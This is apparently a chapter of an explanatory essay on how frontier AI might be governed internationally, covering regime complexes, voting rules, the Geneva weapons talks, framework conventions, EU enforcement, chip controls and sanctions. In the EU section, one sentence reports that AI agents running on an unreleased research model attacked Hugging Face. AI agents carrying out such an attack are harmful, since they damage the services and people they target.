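In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and Guterres supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. It predicted a regime complex instead, a group of institutions with none above the others, which is how climate change and global health are already governed.

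The Carnegie Endowment sees three advantages in dividing the work among several bodies. Different bodies can work on scientific assessment, common standards, access to AI and military risks at the same time. Each can have the members its task requires, including companies where that helps. Governments can start with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty. A dispute in one body also need not stop the work of another. For example, the United States opposed the UN panel's appointments but remained in the network of institutes that compare safety tests.

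The disadvantages of having several institutions are gaps, duplication and rivalry. Nobody coordinates the work, so it is hard to hold any government responsible for work left undone. A government that dislikes one institution can move to a friendlier one or found a competitor. The Carnegie Endowment thought this especially likely between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China. This was a good forecast, since Pax Silica and WAICO followed within about two and a half years. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so a country does not yet have to choose between them. It can also take the benefits of each without accepting a safety obligation from either.

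A report published on 10 November 2026 by AI100, a long-term study run by Stanford University, is more critical of the result. According to Kommersant, the report concludes that summits, treaties and declarations are emerging piecemeal, that the summits' declarations have neither legal force nor any effect on norms, and that rules will work only if the United States and China cooperate. The declarations do lack legal force, but California's law on safety frameworks, which followed the companies' promises in Seoul, suggests that they have had some effect on norms.

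The most likely outcome is a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them, because this is what forms when governments cannot agree on a more unified system. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether one of those institutions can bind the few states and companies that matter most.

### Who can block a decision

A group's voting rule can matter more than its membership. The table compares how four rules that existing institutions use would apply to a state with leading AI companies.

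| Rule | Example | What a leading AI power could do under it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The UN treaty on certain conventional weapons | Block any decision, as could every other member |
| Nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member | UN Security Council | Block any decision on action, if it is a permanent member |
| Votes weighted by economic size | International Monetary Fund, where the largest decisions need 85% and the United States has about 16% | Block the largest decisions if it has enough votes |
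| Two-thirds of all parties, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Adjustments to existing controls under the Montreal Protocol on ozone | Lose the vote and still have to comply |

Consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each of 128 states has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none objects is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In practice, objections come from the states with the most to lose rather than at random.

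The Montreal Protocol's voting rule looks the most suitable for AI, since neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other group. But no voting rule can stop a great power from leaving. If members tightened a training limit despite American or Chinese opposition, the country that objected might withdraw.

### What consensus produced in Geneva

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons are the longest-running attempt to reach consensus on a use of AI. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A single country can block an agreement.

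The convention's November 2026 conference in Geneva was supposed to decide what to do after more than a decade of discussion. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines from killing without human control or accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year and to ban the use of such weapons against people. Nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones (2026).

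On 21 November the UN conference on AI weapons agreed to two more years of talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

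Nakamitsu has a point, because the objectors kept taking part in the talks and the word "elaborate" at least refers to an agreement. Still, if nearly all of the 100 were parties to the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its members and would have won a vote that required two-thirds, whereas consensus gave them a process with no promised result.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments frustrated with that convention did this in the 1990s, agreeing a ban on anti-personnel landmines in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European countries that feared Russia left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that a ban is hard to keep when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it.

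As in Geneva, the United States would have a veto in any consensus body on frontier models, and it has resisted binding limits on civilian AI too. Russia would also have a veto, but none of the leading frontier developers is Russian, so a smaller body could exclude Russia with little loss of safety.

In other respects, civilian AI may be easier to regulate than autonomous weapons. An army that gives up a weapon loses something it wants to use against an enemy, whereas a government that requires a developer to test its model loses some time and helps protect its own citizens, among others. Regulators also have ways to influence companies that they would not have with a foreign army, because companies need customers. But a civilian model can also have military uses. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. A government whose military depends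 on a company's model has less reason to accept foreign limits on it.

### General duties first, protocols later

A framework convention lets states start cooperating before they agree on the details. They first accept a treaty with shared aims, general duties and a schedule of meetings. At those meetings they negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with specific obligations. A state can usually join the convention without accepting every protocol.

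The ozone treaties are the most successful example. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer, but did not limit any chemical. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. They later tightened this requirement to a near-complete phase-out, and every UN member has joined the protocol.

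The climate treaties began the same way and have achieved much less. The 1992 convention contained general duties, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for developed countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half since 1992.

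The protocols differed mainly in what they required and who stood to lose. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas almost every economy relied on fossil fuels, which had no cheap substitute at the time. The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 had a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes.

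Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few producers and a trade that governments can restrict, but the interests involved are large, as they are with climate change. Ozone-depleting chemicals were a small part of their makers' business, whereas frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and no harmless substitute is available.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, apply the model to AI. Their convention would have three aims: to share AI's benefits, to reduce its global risks, and to make legitimate decisions about choices that affect everyone. A protocol on public safety could divide AI into four levels:

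1. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated rules.
2. Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
3. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.
4. Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed.

A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. There would also be a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. A core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but the protocol should eventually apply to every country.

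The four levels should be acceptable to most countries because they put most of the burden on a few developers. Deciding which level a model belongs in before anyone has trained it is difficult. If a country's leading company could lose its next model to the joint laboratory, that country's government would have a strong reason to argue for placing the model in level two.

Time is the other difficulty. Ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from a convention to a protocol, and climate negotiators took more than five years. At the rate given in the UN panel's July report, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle would grow between 20-fold and 180-fold in 30 months. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore want states to adopt both the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the advantage of a framework convention, which is that states can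 join before they have settled the hard questions.

### Market access: Europe's powers over AI models

A regulator of a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules without a treaty. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

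The Commission can demand documents from a developer and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

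Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $50 billion, a fifth of them in the EU. The largest fine would be $1.5 billion, but a ban on its models would put up to $10 billion a year at risk. The company could treat the fine as a business expense, but not the loss of the EU market.

This power has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. The AI Act excludes military and national-security uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased research model, so the Commission would probably have had little authority over that model. A company could also keep its strongest model out of Europe, in which case Europeans would lose the product but could still be harmed by an accident with it in California.

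Political pressure can also weaken the threat of enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The Commission has to weigh such retaliation whenever it considers withdrawing a major American model from the market. Even so, the EU has a named enforcer, a measurable threshold and a penalty, which no global agreement on frontier AI has.

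### Chips, benefits and sanctions

A government that controls access to chips has leverage over other states as well as over companies. Sky News Arabia reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China in the week of the November summit in Shenzhen. Such controls take years to have their full effect, because a country keeps the chips it already has. They also work only against buyers. No other country could stop the United States from training a model by refusing to sell it NVIDIA's designs, though Taiwan or the Netherlands could withhold a vital part of the supply chain. China can also retaliate, and has threatened to restrict some strategic exports.

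A penalty can change behaviour only if the other side can avoid it by complying. If Washington restricts chip sales whether or not China accepts safety rules, the restrictions give China no reason to accept them.

Shared benefits work in the opposite direction, by giving members something to lose. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty larger than 1 unit would have stopped a state from racing. Suppose that members of an agreement share medical discoveries and computing power worth 2 units to each, and that a state that cheats has an 80% chance of being caught and excluded. It would then lose 1.6 units on average, more than the 1 unit needed to deter it. The same offer would hardly influence a state that expected to make the discoveries itself, so benefits are better at keeping middle-sized and poorer countries in an agreement than at restraining the leading states.

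Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose as a penalty. Any state can impose its own, but only the UN Security Council can oblige every UN member to take part. It can do so, and can also authorise force, if it finds a threat to international peace.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. A briefing creates no obligations, but this one put the subject before the only UN body that can impose them on every state.

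The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto enforcement action. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the two states most likely to be responsible for a violation could each block the response. A permanent member could also protect a friendly state. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

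The Security Council is more promising against terrorists and other private groups. Its resolution 1540, passed in 2004, required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of such groups' hands. All five permanent members agreed because none wanted terrorists to have these weapons. A similar resolution could require every country to criminalize using AI to help build a biological weapon, but it would do little about a reckless training run in a permanent member's territory.

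### Do safety rules keep poor countries poor?

Many governments and researchers suspect that safety rules would preserve the lead of the countries that already have advanced AI. A limit on training would keep the present ranking in place, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons. Complying would also take a larger share of a small company's sales. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with yearly sales of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of them on the test, while a start-up in Nairobi with sales of $40 million would spend half.

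The Carnegie Endowment suggests that international initiatives have focused more on AI's dangers than on its benefits partly because they include too few policymakers from the global South. China appeals to this grievance. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, its foreign ministry argued in October that developing countries need a stronger voice and that every country should gain the basic capacity to develop AI independently.

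The rules currently have little effect on poor countries. A start-up adapting an existing model for local farmers would fall far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But a country that hopes to reach the frontier of AI development in ten years would then need permission to build something that American companies built without it.

Defenders of the rules can also point out that without any rules, the leading companies would still keep their lead, and poorer countries would be exposed to those companies' accidents with no right to information or compensation. The objection therefore has little force against incident reporting or pre-release testing, which mainly burden the leading companies, but it is much stronger against export controls and a long freeze on training.

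Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose combining safety duties with benefits. They note that only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, so many could not use an AI model even if it were free. They also argue that governments and companies will more readily promise to share the gains from AI before anyone has made them. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would give away their profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. That level is now more than $1 trillion a year, a profit no company has ever made, so companies could sign without giving up any current profits, but the clause might never help anyone.

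The Montreal Protocol's ozone fund is a better precedent because it paid for specific work on a known timetable. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. A refrigerator factory that kept using its old chemicals for a decade added slightly to global emissions, but a single dangerous model from an exempt country could harm everyone. An AI agreement would do better to compensate poorer countries with money, computing power and votes than with exemptions from its safety rules.
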